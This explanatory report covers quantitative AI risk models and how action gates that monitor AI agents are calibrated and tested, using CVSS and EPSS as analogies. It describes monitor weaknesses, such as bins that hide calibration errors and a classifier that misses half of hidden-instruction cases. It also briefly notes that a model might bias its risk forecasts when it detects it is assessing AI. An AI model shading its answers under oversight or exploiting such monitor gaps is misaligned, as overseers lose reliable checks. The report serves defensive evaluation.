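| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Repair cost per success | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Annual loss | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, the squared logarithms of their ratios add up to the squared logarithm of the total's ratio. This holds almost exactly here. Learning the exact chance of success would therefore reduce the total's ratio only from about 200 to about 50, so no single study of attackers' success rates could make this estimate precise.

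The factors are probably not independent, because attacks that succeed more often should attract more criminals. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be 10 or 50, and the success rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. With one attack per group, the average number of successes is 1.8 if the two factors are independent, but 2.6 if the high values always occur together. SaferAI does not model this link.

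Replacing the simulated experts with human ones changes the result even more. The simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving three quantities would cut the estimated loss to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk from AI was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

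The humans made odd judgements too. One, apparently without noticing, estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the calculated risk falls when attackers get AI. One reason is that the simulated experts expected current tools to mislead or slow down such skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. A shorter upper tail lowers the average, so part of the fall may be an artefact of how the simulated experts express uncertainty.

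For now, SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. Its estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders do not respond with new measures. A release decision instead requires comparing the expected harm if the company releases the particular model, safeguards included, with the expected harm if it does not. If criminals can already use an equally capable model, releasing another might add little harm. The method does show which factors would have to change to alter the result, and which of them experts disagree about.

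### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a broader network in their paper on cyber thresholds. It would estimate whether AI has changed the whole threat enough to cross a threshold, whereas SaferAI's model follows one attack from start to finish. The network would include the quality of defences as well as the abilities of attackers. An expert's estimate would count as a certain number of observations, like the prior weight in a Beta distribution, and new data would then update it.

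Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They list evidence that could go into the network but do not calculate a risk. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of messages from an automated AI system, the same as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing messages. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier.

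Multiplying the two increases to conclude that AI has made phishing 18 times as harmful assumes that AI caused all the growth in attacks and that criminals now write all their messages as well as the system in the experiment did. A network can represent these two assumptions separately, but someone still has to estimate how far each one is true.

A broad network also needs many more probabilities. Suppose a factor has four possible levels and depends on five others, each with four levels. The five have 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations of levels, and each combination needs three probabilities (the fourth follows because they add up to 100%), so this one factor requires 3,072 probabilities. SaferAI avoids needing most of these by making each attack step depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score.

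The Berkeley network could produce a probability that the risk is "intolerable", but a developer would still have to decide how high that probability must be to stop a release. Jackson and colleagues consider the definition of intolerable risk a question for society that statistics can't settle.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

For the worst outcomes, people have often asked forecasters directly instead of building a detailed model. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions). In its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap.

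The institute later asked biology experts and superforecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a difficult laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

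Most participants did not expect an AI to reach that level before 2030, but further testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. Their error about timing doesn't show whether they were right about the consequences. Even five years without such an epidemic would barely help settle that, since the chance of five such years is 98.5% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 92.7% if it is 1.5%.

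### Should policy use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such forecasts. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, but there is no comparable set of past cases for extinction by AI.
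- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observations. No comparable theory exists for AI catastrophe.
- **Judgement.** Without data or theory, a forecast can only be as good as the forecaster, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting unique or extremely rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that political legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons they can examine when it restricts their freedom, and that a number based on private judgement is not such a reason.

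The blogger Scott Alexander defends probabilities without known frequencies in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that people have to act on uncertain beliefs, and can state them more clearly with a number than with a word like "unlikely". Giving a number need not imply much knowledge, since 50% is a sensible probability for heads even if nobody knows the coin's bias. Some forecasters also have good records on one-off events such as elections and wars, and about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance happen.

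That record answers a general objection to assigning probabilities to unique events, but it is much weaker support for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. Even if the second is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the record would then slightly favour the first. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that these forecasts can hardly be checked. But Apostolakis's defence of numerical risk estimates for nuclear plants applies here too, since a government that does nothing has also judged the risk low enough to accept.

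Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk is negligible. The tournament's figures can show when disagreement about the risk matters. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe. If the risk is 3%, the measure is worthwhile when the harm from the catastrophe is more than 67 times the cost of the measure. If the risk is 0.38%, the harm must be more than 526 times the cost. People with these two estimates would disagree about the measure only when the ratio of harm to cost is between 67 and 526.

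Another option is to combine probability estimates with rules that apply whatever the estimate. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found this combination in all five sectors they reviewed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. For AI, developers could model the risks, independent experts could audit the work, and regulators could compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues also want firm guarantees for the most severe harms, but developers don't understand the inner workings of current models well enough to give them. Guarantees about the surrounding software, such as permissions that prevent an agent from reaching certain systems, are more realistic.

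### Open questions from a 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss what quantitative AI risk models still lack. One problem is that any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the total estimated risk may be only a lower bound. If that total exceeds a developer's limit, the developer has a reason to stop the release. A total below the limit is weaker evidence for approving the model, because the omitted scenarios could still push the risk over the limit.

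Adding detail to a model does not necessarily make it more accurate. Ten factors form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and most current models assume that none are. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very complex models. They preferred several simpler ones with different assumptions, which can be useful even if their totals differ. Two models' estimates of annual loss might differ tenfold, for example, while the same safeguard reduces the loss most in both. That would help a developer choose a safeguard, but would not settle whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

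The experts also disagreed about using language models as forecasters. Such forecasters are cheap to run and can answer thousands of questions, but they may share the blind spots of the models whose risks they estimate. A more capable model might give biased answers if it detected that it was helping to assess AI. Developers could compare its estimates with those of human experts, but these are not a reliable standard where the experts disagree.

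Researchers can test some parts of a catastrophe model, although they cannot test the whole model against catastrophes that have not happened. For example, they could run a randomised trial that gives some novices access to an AI, then compare how many with and without access complete a step of an attack. If the model predicts that AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 100 people in each group would normally detect the difference. The trial would not measure how many criminals would attempt the attack or how much damage they would do.

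Risk models also go out of date quickly. The participants wanted developers to record the evidence behind every assumption and review the model after any major change, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack. They also thought an organisation should not audit a developer to which it sells other services.

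## Measuring whether a gate's probabilities are calibrated

An action gate, unlike a release gate, makes enough decisions to test its probabilities directly against outcomes. The probabilities are calibrated if they match how often harm occurs, so that about 10% of the actions assigned a 10% probability of harm turn out harmful. If the gate assigns 5% when the true rate is 15%, it may approve actions that it should block under its own loss function.

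### A reliability diagram from 1,000 actions

Suppose a team runs 1,000 agent actions in a test environment without blocking any of them. It records the gate's probability for each action and whether the action did harm. To keep the example small, the gate gives only four different probabilities:

| Stated probability of harm | Actions | Harmful | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 1% |
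| 5% | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 30% | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated gate's points all lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 5% lies well above it, because harm in that group is three times as common as stated. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of 15 or more harmful actions in 100 would be less than one in 5,000.

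Gates give many different probabilities, so analysts sort them into bins and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the observed rate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each bin. For example, if the 5% bin contains a tenth of the actions and has a gap of 10 percentage points, and the other bins have no gap, the error is 1 percentage point.

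The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A harmful action with a stated probability of 5% contributes (1 − 0.05)², or 0.9025, and a safe one contributes 0.05², or 0.0025. The average over all 1,000 actions is 0.0407.

A forecaster who states the base rate, 7.3%, for every action has a calibration error of zero, because 73 of the 1,000 actions are harmful. That is better than the gate's error, but the forecasts are useless for choosing which actions to block. They lack what ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* calls discrimination, which is how well a model separates cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the base-rate forecaster's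 score, 0.0677, is worse than the gate's.

The losses differ even more. With a loss ratio of 9, approving one harmful action counts as much as blocking nine safe ones, and the threshold is 10%. The base-rate forecaster approves everything, including 73 harmful actions, for a loss of 657. The gate approves 23 harmful actions and blocks 50 safe ones, for a loss of 257.

### Errors near the threshold

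The gate's average calibration error is only 1 percentage point, but all of it falls on actions just below the threshold. The gate approves the 100 actions rated 5%, for a loss of 135, when blocking them would reduce that loss to 85. Correcting that one probability would lower the gate's total loss from 257 to 207 but barely improve its Brier score, from 0.0407 to 0.0397. If the gate instead stated 4% rather than 1% for the 800 safest actions, its calibration error would rise to 3.4 points, but its decisions would not change.

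Wide bins can hide an error completely. Many studies use 15 bins of equal width, the lowest of which runs from 0 to 6.7%. Suppose a gate gives 1,000 actions a probability of 0.5% and another 1,000 a probability of 5%, but the true rates are the other way round. All 2,000 actions fall in the lowest bin, where the average stated probability and the observed rate are both 2.75%, so the measured error is zero. With a threshold of 1%, the gate approves the more dangerous group and blocks the safer one. A gate for rare harms therefore needs narrow bins around its threshold, and many outcomes to fill them.

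### Calibrated enough for the decision

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker requirement called decision calibration. It applies to a chosen set of loss functions and the decision rules that follow from them. For each combination of loss function and decision rule, the average loss calculated from the stated probabilities must equal the actual average loss.

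For a gate with one threshold, it is enough to check that the average stated probability matches the harm rate among the approved actions and, separately, among the blocked ones. The example gate passes for the blocked actions, where both figures are 50%. It fails for the approved actions, where the average stated probability is 1.4% and the harm rate is 2.6%. Anyone who relied on its probabilities would expect a loss of 167 instead of 257.

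A gate can pass both comparisons and still give wrong probabilities to some groups. Suppose none of the actions rated 1% were harmful and 13 of those rated 5% were. The approved actions would then include 13 harmful ones, as predicted, but the gate would have lower losses if it blocked the 5% group. Adding loss ratios to the set gives more thresholds to check and catches more errors of this kind. If the set includes every loss ratio, a gate with two outcomes has to be fully calibrated to pass.

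The advantage of decision calibration, the weaker requirement, in needing less data is greater when a gate distinguishes many kinds of harm. A gate that rates each of ten harms as low, medium or high can give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of ratings, and full calibration requires the right harm rates for every one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues showed that the data needed for decision calibration grow much more slowly with the number of outcomes when the user has only a few actions to choose from.

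*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a cautious user who knows only that the forecasts are decision-calibrated gets the best worst-case result by acting on them as if they were correct. In the example, if the gate had passed both comparisons, following it would give a loss of 167 however the harm was distributed within the approved and blocked groups. Also blocking the 5% group might give a loss of 267, because all 13 harmful approvals could be in the 1% group. A user with outcomes for each group doesn't have to plan for that worst case and can do better.

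### Outcomes that blocking prevents

The team could fill in the whole table only because it let every action run. In normal use, a blocked action has no outcome to record. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem. In one of their examples, a court can learn whether a defendant commits a crime while on bail only if the judge grants bail.

Suppose only one of the 60 actions rated 30% is harmful, instead of 18. Blocking them all gives a loss of 59, while approving them would give a loss of 9. But the operator's records are the same in both cases, with 900 approved actions, 23 of them harmful, and 100 blocked actions without outcomes. The operator can learn from these records that the gate approves too much, but not that it blocks too much. Retraining the gate on its own records doesn't help, because they contain no outcomes for the kinds of action it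 blocks. Banks avoid this problem when they backtest their models, because they make a profit or loss every day whatever the model predicted.

One remedy is a random audit. Suppose the gate has blocked 6,000 actions it rated 30% likely to be harmful, and engineers pick 200 at random and work out what each would have done. If five would have been harmful, the estimated rate is 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 5.7%. The whole interval is below the 10% threshold, so the gate should have approved this group. The sample has to be random because users mostly complain about mistaken blocks, so an audit of complaints would make the gate look more overcautious than it is. The engineers can still audit some groups at higher rates than others if they record the rates and weight the results to match. If they audit one in 30 actions in a group, each harmful action they find counts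 as 30.

Replaying blocked actions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, is safer than letting them run for real. Real runs would give more reliable outcome data, but if the gate's 30% estimate of the chance of harm is right, about 60 of 200 audited actions would do harm. Sandbox replay works well for a database change but badly for an email, because nobody can replay how the recipient would have reacted.

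A related problem is that some harms from approved actions take time to appear. Suppose 60% of harms come to light within a day and 95% within a month. A team that closes its records after a day will observe a harm rate of 6% when the true rate is 10%, and will conclude that a calibrated gate exaggerates the risk. Reviewing a random sample again after a month would correct most of this error. The reviewers should not see the gate's probability, since it could influence their verdict.

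### Models that return probabilities

Gate designers no longer have to train their own classifier to get a probability. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe released Jev, a model that generates no text. Given a description of a situation and one or more closed questions, it returns a probability for each possible answer. The questions can be yes/no, a choice from a list or a rating on a scale. Willison's *Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Decisions API, built on its GPT-6 Luna model, supports the same three types and also accepts images. OpenAI made the API generally available on 22 October (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026), and Microsoft-Decision-1 came out the same month. These models are cheap enough to check every action an agent takes. Jev, for example, costs about 4 cents per million input tokens (word fragments).

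TypeSafe and Microsoft both describe their probabilities as calibrated. But Islam (2026) points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* that TypeSafe's launch post used the predictions of larger models as its reference. That measures agreement with those models, which may be wrong, rather than with outcomes.

Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes an example gate built on Microsoft-Decision-1. The gate gives the model the user's task, the material the agent has read, and the action the agent proposes, such as a $450 refund for an item that cost $45. It then asks five questions:

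- Is the action within the scope of the task?
- Is it destructive?
- Does it come from instructions hidden in the material the agent read?
- How risky is it, from low to critical?
- Should the verdict be to allow it, ask a human or block it?

Fixed thresholds in ordinary code turn the answers into one of the three verdicts.

Like any fixed thresholds, these imply losses. With a perfect reviewer, for example, allowing every action with less than a 30% probability of being destructive would treat a review as 30% as bad as the destruction. The question about the verdict is harder to interpret because whether to block an action depends on the losses as well as the facts, so no outcome can show that a 70% probability for "block" was right. Microsoft also reports that the model's answers rarely change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. That is useful, but a model can give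 the same wrong probability every time. *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises developers to validate the model and its thresholds on examples like those they expect in use.

### What independent tests found

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) compares six such models, including Jev and OpenAI's, on 100 records from an apartment leasing agent. People had already marked which records contained an error, such as a failed booking. By default, the models flag a record at a probability of 0.50 or more, which suits calibrated probabilities and a loss ratio of 1. Husain and Saha warn that a model could give every failure a probability of 0.40 and every success 0.10, in which case a threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly but a threshold of 0.50 would catch no failures.

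Husain and Saha looked at how each model performed across the full range of thresholds. Three of the six, including OpenAI's, could catch at least 80% of the failures while being right about at least 80% of the records they flagged, but Jev could not. These results are rough because there were only 100 records. If 40 of the records contained failures and a model caught 32 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 91%. Husain and Saha chose thresholds that give false alarms and misses equal weight, but a gate's designer should set the threshold using the gate's loss ratio.

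*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets for less than $10. The expected calibration error was 2.8 percentage points across all the multiple-choice questions, but sometimes much larger on individual datasets. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), which presents a competing model, tested Jev on questions that require calculation.

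| Test of Jev | Cases | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deußer and colleagues, all multiple-choice questions | 279,925 | 2.8 points |
| Deußer and colleagues, naming the emotion in a text | 2,000 | 27.9 points |
| Deußer and colleagues, detecting hidden instructions | 116 | 23.6 points |
| Islam, sorting messages to a bank | 1,232 | 8.6 points |
| *StartLux-Decision*, questions that require calculation | 7,800 | 13.8 points |

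Detecting hidden instructions is the most relevant of these tasks for a gate. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half the cases. It gave a text with hidden instructions a higher probability than a harmless one about 98% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more cases. On a set of clauses from German consumer contracts, where Jev ranked the void clauses poorly, changing the threshold made no difference.

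The direction of the error also depended on the type of request. For single yes/no questions, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 47%, against a true rate of 52%. For requests that covered many labels at once, most of them rare, the average was 21%, against a true rate of 4%. A correction fitted to one type of request would increase the error on the other.

In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) tested Jev on questions whose exact probabilities follow from the information given. Its answers were off by an average of 8 percentage points in the yes/no format, but by 24 points when the options were "true" and "false". Porcedda shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 100, asking a person has a loss of 45, and Jev gives "true" a probability of 63%. The system then acts as if the statement is true, because that has the lowest expected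 loss, 37. Porcedda's correction lowers the probability to 40%, which makes acting as if the statement is false the best choice, with an expected loss of 40.

Some corrections need little data. Islam fitted a single adjustment to 50 labelled messages and reduced the typical error on the others from 9.2 points to 5.9. But Jev had given the correct category a probability of exactly zero in 6% of the messages, which no such adjustment can fix. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to extract facts from police reports of car crashes and compared its answers with 2,416 human judgments. Recalibrating on those judgments reduced the error by a factor of 3.3.

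They also noticed that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which limits its accuracy for rare events. In a gate, any probability below 0.5% would appear as zero. At a loss ratio above 199, the threshold is also below 0.5%, so the gate could not distinguish some actions it should block from those it should approve.

Results from other people's data can't replace a test on the gate's own actions. The US Food and Drug Administration, which in May 2026 published software for measuring calibration, warns that the measurements can mislead if the test data don't represent the intended use.

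### Estimating a new gate's harm from old runs

A team can also estimate how much harm a gate would let through without relying on its probabilities at all. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, present a method for doing this before the gate goes live. The team starts with records of complete runs, or episodes, in which nothing was blocked, and works out where the new gate would have stepped in. This leads to three cases:

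- **The gate never steps in.** The recorded outcome still applies.
- **The gate ends the episode.** Any harm before that point still counts, and the team decides in advance what loss to assign to a stopped episode.
- **The gate refuses an action and lets the agent try again.** The records can't show what the agent would do next, so the team restores a saved copy of the system and runs the episode from there.

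The researchers tested this on two gates that let a coding agent try again after a refusal. They had 7,200 recorded episodes and would approve a gate only if they could show that at most 25% of episodes did harm and at least 37% succeeded.

| Share of episodes | Milder gate | Stricter gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With at least one refusal | 14% | 41% |
| With harm, from the records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
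| With harm, after the reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| With harm, when the gate ran live | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The records alone were not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, both estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the live result, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The researchers approved the stricter gate and rejected the milder one, as they would have done from the live runs. If they had treated every refusal as the end of the episode, they would have estimated the milder gate's harm at 24.5% and approved it.

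The method assumes that only the gate changes, that the agent does not behave differently in anticipation of it, and that the restored copies behave like the live system. These assumptions can easily fail. When the researchers replaced the agent's model, the new model did not reproduce any of the 99 recorded episodes, so the old records were uninformative. When they told the agent about the gate, it abandoned more tasks than expected from the records. In a test where one agent took over from another, starting the second agent in a clean workspace gave an estimate of 17.8%, compared with 11.5% in the live runs.

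For a gate that ends episodes, the records also need to give the step at which each harm occurred. With that information, the researchers could show that harm was at most 6.4%, but without it they could show only that it was at most 15.9%, because some of the harm might have happened before the gate ended the episode.

### Setting a threshold from a harm budget

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, start from the amount of harm a team will accept and work back to a threshold. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits average loss without assuming that the scores are calibrated. The team records n episodes without a gate and calculates, for each possible threshold, how many would have done harm before the gate stopped them. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which

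(1 + harmful episodes) / (n + 1) ≤ harm budget

The added 1 allows for the next episode being harmful. With 492 recorded episodes and a budget of 5%, at most 23 of them may be harmful. The smallest budget the formula allows is 1 / (n + 1), or 0.2% here. A budget of one harmful episode in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 recorded episodes.

The method counts harmful episodes because counting harmful actions can be very misleading. If every 20-step episode contained one harmful action, only 5% of actions would be harmful, even though every episode would be. In one of the researchers' tests, a gate calibrated on actions stayed within its budget while 13.3% of episodes were harmful, the same share as with no gate.

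G-CARB adds a way to choose which earlier steps the gate considers, such as those linking a private file to an outgoing email. In tests with two AI agents, average harm stayed within the budget, and at medium budgets the agents completed more tasks than when the gate considered every earlier step. But choosing the same number of steps at random worked almost as well. At strict budgets, the gates stopped nearly all of one agent's episodes.

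The guarantee applies only to the average. If a tenth of an agent's tasks involve a production database and half of those do harm, while all other tasks are safe, the agent still meets a budget of 5%. The method also requires the gate to do nothing until it stops the episode, since a warning or a refusal could change what the agent does next. Finally, future episodes must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the combined episodes is equally probable. A new model, new tools or a different mix of tasks can break this assumption, and the team then has to record new episodes without the gate.

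## How to tell a calibrated gate from one that only looks calibrated

Most people who have to trust a gate can't rerun its vendor's tests or audit the actions it blocked. They read the documentation instead, and a page of equations can make a gate look better founded than it is.

### An equation that made no sense

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested how readers react to irrelevant mathematics. He paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Both abstracts came from well-cited papers, one about how foragers share food and the other about how a criminal record affects job applicants. For each reader, Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times,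 and the equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

| Field of degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |
| All | 200 | +4.7 points |

Of the results for the four fields, only the last two were statistically significant. Experience reading research did not seem to help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

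The effect is modest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 7.6 points for the overall average. These readers were paid 50 cents and spent about five minutes on the task, so a company buying a gate would presumably look more carefully. There seems to be no published direct replication, though Eriksson cites a similar 2008 experiment in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

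Numbers can also distract people who do engage with them. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three preregistered studies with 3,193 participants, in which numbers in a problem tempted people to calculate even when the right answer required none. A reviewer could similarly check every multiplication in a gate's specification and never ask where the numbers came from.

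Formal decoration is mathematics that makes a decision look derived even though its numbers are unsupported or its output changes nothing. Eriksson's equation is a pure example, because deleting it would not have changed either study. A gate's formula is harder to judge because it does produce the decisions.

### Numbers as a defence against distrust

Vendors may have a reason to publish even poor formulas. In IAI's *Trust in numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter argues that institutions often turn to numbers in response to distrust from others. One of his examples is the US Army engineers who justified dams and other water projects by comparing costs with benefits. Once they had stated this standard, opponents could hold them to it at public hearings and in court. The engineers then had to turn their makeshift calculations into formal ones, which others came to admire as a model of rational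 planning.

According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), people still fought over how to count costs and benefits under the formal rules, and the assessments changed with political pressure. Whether a profession had to accept numbers depended on its power. Teachers could not stop standardised testing, while doctors kept their personal judgement for diagnosis. Regulators did make doctors accept objective measures for evaluating drugs.

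If Porter is right, the most distrusted organisations have the strongest incentive to publish formulas, so a formula in a gate's documentation is weak evidence that the gate works. But the engineers' opponents also benefited from the published standard, because they could enforce it. A gate's formula can help outsiders in the same way if they can check it.

### A severity score built from opinion

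Computer security has two widely used scores that differ in this respect. Companies use both to decide which publicly known software flaws to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams, publishes both.

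To calculate a CVSS score, an analyst answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, and looks up a number for each answer. If an attack can't spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary, version 3 uses these formulas:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

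base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

For the worst flaw of this kind, the exploitability inputs are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, and the three impact inputs are 0.56 each. These give an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 5.87, so the score is 9.8, or "critical". If the attacker instead needs physical access, careful preparation, administrator rights and a user's help, exploitability falls by 97%, to 0.12, but the score falls only to 6.0, or "medium", because it adds exploitability to impact. An expected loss would fall almost in proportion to the probability, since it multiplies probability by loss.

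*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) points out that the CVSS specification doesn't explain any of the constants in its equations, or why the equation for flaws that let an attacker cross a security boundary includes a term raised to the 15th power. The experts who maintain CVSS had labelled a set of real flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to find an equation that gave each one a score in the right range. The mathematicians couldn't quite manage it, so the specification allows for an error of 0.5 points. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because the experts didn't publish the data.

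Mell and colleagues therefore tested the equation in another way. They had 12 of the experts compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database, and merged the answers into one ranking. Many sets of scores would fit that ranking, and the official scores differed from the closest set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Mell and colleagues conclude that people can use the equation without understanding how it works. That is reasonable for people who want to know what its maintainers think. But the test only compared opinions, so it can't show whether a flaw with a high score is more likely to cause harm.

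Version 4's judgements are better documented. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts compared 270 groups of flaws with one another, and the groups were ranked from these comparisons using a method for ranking chess players. Five members of a team of more than 30 then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the team averaged their choices. FIRST also warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, because it measures only severity.

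According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a system in November 2026 for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The system is modelled on CVSS.

### A probability checked against attacks

EPSS version 3 is a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees and uses 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) trained it on a year of data ending in October 2022, then used it to predict which of about 192,000 known flaws attackers would try to exploit between 1 and 30 December. They compared the predictions with what security sensors recorded. Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 of the flaws, or about 4%.

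| Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of fixed flaws that attackers tried | Share of attacked flaws fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 58.1% | About 6% | 82.1% |
| EPSS probability of 8.8% or more | 7.3% | About 46% | 82% |
| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| On the US government's list of known exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Included in Metasploit, a security testing tool | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

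Fixing flaws at random would give about 4% in the third column, so choosing them by a high CVSS score was only slightly better than chance. This result doesn't count against CVSS as a measure of severity, but it is a good reason not to use it to forecast which flaws will be attacked. EPSS covered the same share of attacked flaws with about an eighth of the work.

The EPSS probabilities were also close to the observed rates on a reliability diagram, and their Brier score was 0.0162, which Jacobs and colleagues call very low. Low Brier scores are easy to get for rare events, and giving every flaw a 4% probability would have scored about 0.039. EPSS scored less than half that, which is a better reason to trust it than the low score alone.

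The latest version of EPSS is also the best on current data. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, which builds the model, announced version 5 for 15 June 2026. On data from 4 May, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 3 scored 0.78 in 2022 on what appears to be the same measure, but that result isn't comparable because a larger share of flaws were attacked in the month it was tested on.

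EPSS counts every recorded attempt as exploitation, even if the attempt failed or the target didn't have the flaw. Its sensors detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and they are better at spotting attacks over a network than attacks that need physical access. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or source code, so outsiders can't recalculate a score. They can still download the scores for any day and compare them with their own records of attacks. Anyone can recalculate a CVSS score, but no record of attacks could show that a 9.8 should have been an 8.

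Neither EPSS nor CVSS is enough for a decision based on expected loss, because EPSS gives only a probability and CVSS describes potential damage in units that a loss function can't use. A company that fixes only flaws with an EPSS probability above 36% acts as if leaving an attacked flaw unfixed were 1.8 times as bad as a needless fix. Jacobs and colleagues arrived at 36% by balancing the last two columns of the table, without asking anyone about losses.

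### Seven tests for a gate

The same questions that separate these two scores can help to separate a well-founded gate from formal decoration.

| Test | A gate passes if | A gate fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded sources | Each constant comes with its data, its elicitation record or the name of the person who chose it and why | The documentation says only "expert-elicited" or "industry standard" |
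| Reproducible output | An outsider can get a published decision from the published inputs | The formula gives a different answer, or an input is missing |
| Countable event | The probability refers to something like "data loss within seven days" | The output is a "risk level" of 0.7 |
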